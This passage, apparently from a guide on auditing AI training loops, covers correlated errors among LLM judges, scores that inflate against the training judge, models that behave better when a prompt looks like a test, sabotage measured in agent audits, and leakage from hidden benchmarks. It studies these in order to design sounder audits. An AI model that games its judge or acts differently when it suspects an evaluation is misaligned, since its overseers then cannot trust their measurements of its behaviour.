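A second judge can expose the first one's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, without letting it write out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at about 20%. A panel that required unanimous approval from three judges of different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

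Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions on whether one sentence follows from another, then calculated how strongly their errors correlated. The formula for reworded prompts works for judges too. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

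independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure of 3.5 for a panel of ten, but found that varying the model family or the style of the prompt didn't eliminate the shared errors.

These errors matter less when the team compares changes instead of levels, because constant biases cancel out. Kaplan notes one exception, when the system's behaviour changed only in ways the judge can't detect. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) relied on the same reasoning in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model with one judge and had a stronger judge from another family rate its answers to separate medical questions every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at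 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias could explain a gap between the two scores but not their movement in opposite directions. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could have changed as the model changed. They used that judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much per token.

Human raters are the main remedy. They should be experts where the subject requires it, and they shouldn't know which system wrote an answer. In the worked example, three systems with 400 alternate answers each would require 3,600 ratings from panels of three. Sampling 100 answers per system would reduce that to 900, but the margin of error on the gain would be about 13 points, so the audit would detect only a large fault in the automatic scorer. Human raters also share some errors. By Kohli's measure, they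 were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which is better than the models but far from full independence.

When a question has a definite answer, the judge can work out its own answer before assessing the system's. In Zhou's experiments, this reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This requires extra computation and a judge that can solve the problem. It could work for a question about whether two drugs interact, but would be much less useful for deciding whether a story glorifies violence.

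### A test of something else

The alternate form may show a small gain because it measures something the loop was not meant to improve. A loop designed to stop a system from giving dangerous instructions hasn't failed if the system's political answers are as biased as before. Phelps raised this objection to the school audits, and statistics alone can't settle it.

The best protection is the written target from the first step. Before testing, people who rely on the system but didn't build the loop can remove any alternate prompts that don't belong to the target, though settling any disagreements takes time. Using two alternate forms that differ from the operational test in different ways also helps. If the gain is small on both, a mismatch in one form is a less likely explanation, but the second form requires the team to write and score another 400 prompts.

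### A model that recognises the audit

A model may behave better whenever a prompt looks like a test. If the loop strengthens this tendency, scores will rise on all the test forms even when behaviour in use has not improved, and the audit will not show the difference.

The obvious remedy is to make the audit resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues simulated continuations of real conversations, OpenAI's models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional safety tests. But the developer needs many real conversations (Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million), permission to use them and a way to remove personal details. Simulations based on public chats avoid these requirements but gave weaker predictions. Agents are harder to test this way because the simulation must also reproduce their tools and files.

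*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) suggests having an AI model that writes audit conversations criticise and improve each message before sending it, which takes more computation. Unrealistic audits can also make a system look worse than it is. The paper cites an audit of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing.

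A team can't rule out test recognition by asking the model whether it noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring recognition and found that their results were barely correlated. It recommends rewriting prompts to resemble real use, varying their templates and including controls that should produce no effect. Kaplan had judges rate how much each of his questions looked like a test, then checked whether the more test-like questions gave different results. They didn't, but he doesn't take this as proof that recognition had no effect.

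### Results that leak back into the loop

An audit form stops being independent once its results influence the loop, even if no one shows the questions to the system. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, a team might sensibly choose the version from step 240, where the stronger judge's score peaked. Having used that score to choose the version, the team would need fresh questions to estimate how good it is.

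Detailed results reveal more about a hidden test set than a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated an attacker who submitted thousands of random combinations of two language models to a benchmark with a hidden test set. When the attacker was told only when a submission set a new record overall score, the final submission ranked first on the hidden test but not on fresh questions in 49% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the attacker also saw results for each task. Few teams would submit so many versions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

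This creates a conflict, because the audit is most informative when it reports each part of the target separately. An independent group could resolve this by holding the questions, studying the detailed results and telling the developers only whether the system passed. The developers would then have less information for fixing a system that fails. Koretz and Béguin suggested a similar third party for schools.

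Rotating test forms limits the damage from any single leak. A team could write three alternate forms at the start, use one for each audit and retire it as soon as anyone acts on the results. This requires three times as many questions at the start, and the team eventually has to write more. The forms will differ somewhat in difficulty, but the team can run the frozen starting system on each one to get a baseline for measuring gains on that form.

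Retired audit questions can go into the operational test, where they help the loop cover more of the target. The others should stay private, because a published question may end up in the next model's training data before the loop starts. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models not yet trained further for particular uses) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers.

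Rotation can also make the operational score harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model couldn't count on a reward for any one of them. This required no extra judge calls. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model still fell after its peak, but by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. Because the change slowed the inflation without stopping it, the team would still have needed an audit.

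### How to read the results

The table assumes the operational score and the forms started at similar levels. "Steady" means any change is too small to matter to the team.

| Operational test | Parallel form | Alternate form | Harmless requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Steady | Steady | The loop fitted the particular questions |
| Rises | Rises | Steady | Steady | The loop fitted the test's style or its scorer |
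| Rises | Rises | Rises less | Fall | Some real gain, much inflation and a loss of usefulness, as in the worked example |
| Rises | Rises | Rises about as much | Steady | Mostly real gain, unless the judges share an error or the model recognises tests |
| Rises | Rises | Rises about as much | Fall | The system refuses more, and whether it has improved depends on the value of the lost answers |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Any result | The loop has damaged parts of the target that the operational test omits |
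| Steady | Steady | Rises | Steady | A real gain that the operational test misses, perhaps because its scorer ignores it |

The control can change the conclusion in any row. If the control, which is told only to revise, gains as much on the alternate form as the full loop does, the improvement may be real, but the scorer's feedback didn't cause it. If the control gains more, the feedback has probably done harm, and the team should drop it even if the full loop has the higher operational score.

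A result that shows no clear change needs an interval too, because a small audit will often find no clear change even when scores have changed. Kaplan reports the 90% interval around each result to show how large a change the audit could have missed. In the worked example, the 2 points specific to the operational questions have a 90% interval of about −5 to 9. The team can rule out a large effect of memorised questions, but not an effect of 8 points, which is as large as the whole gain on the alternate form.
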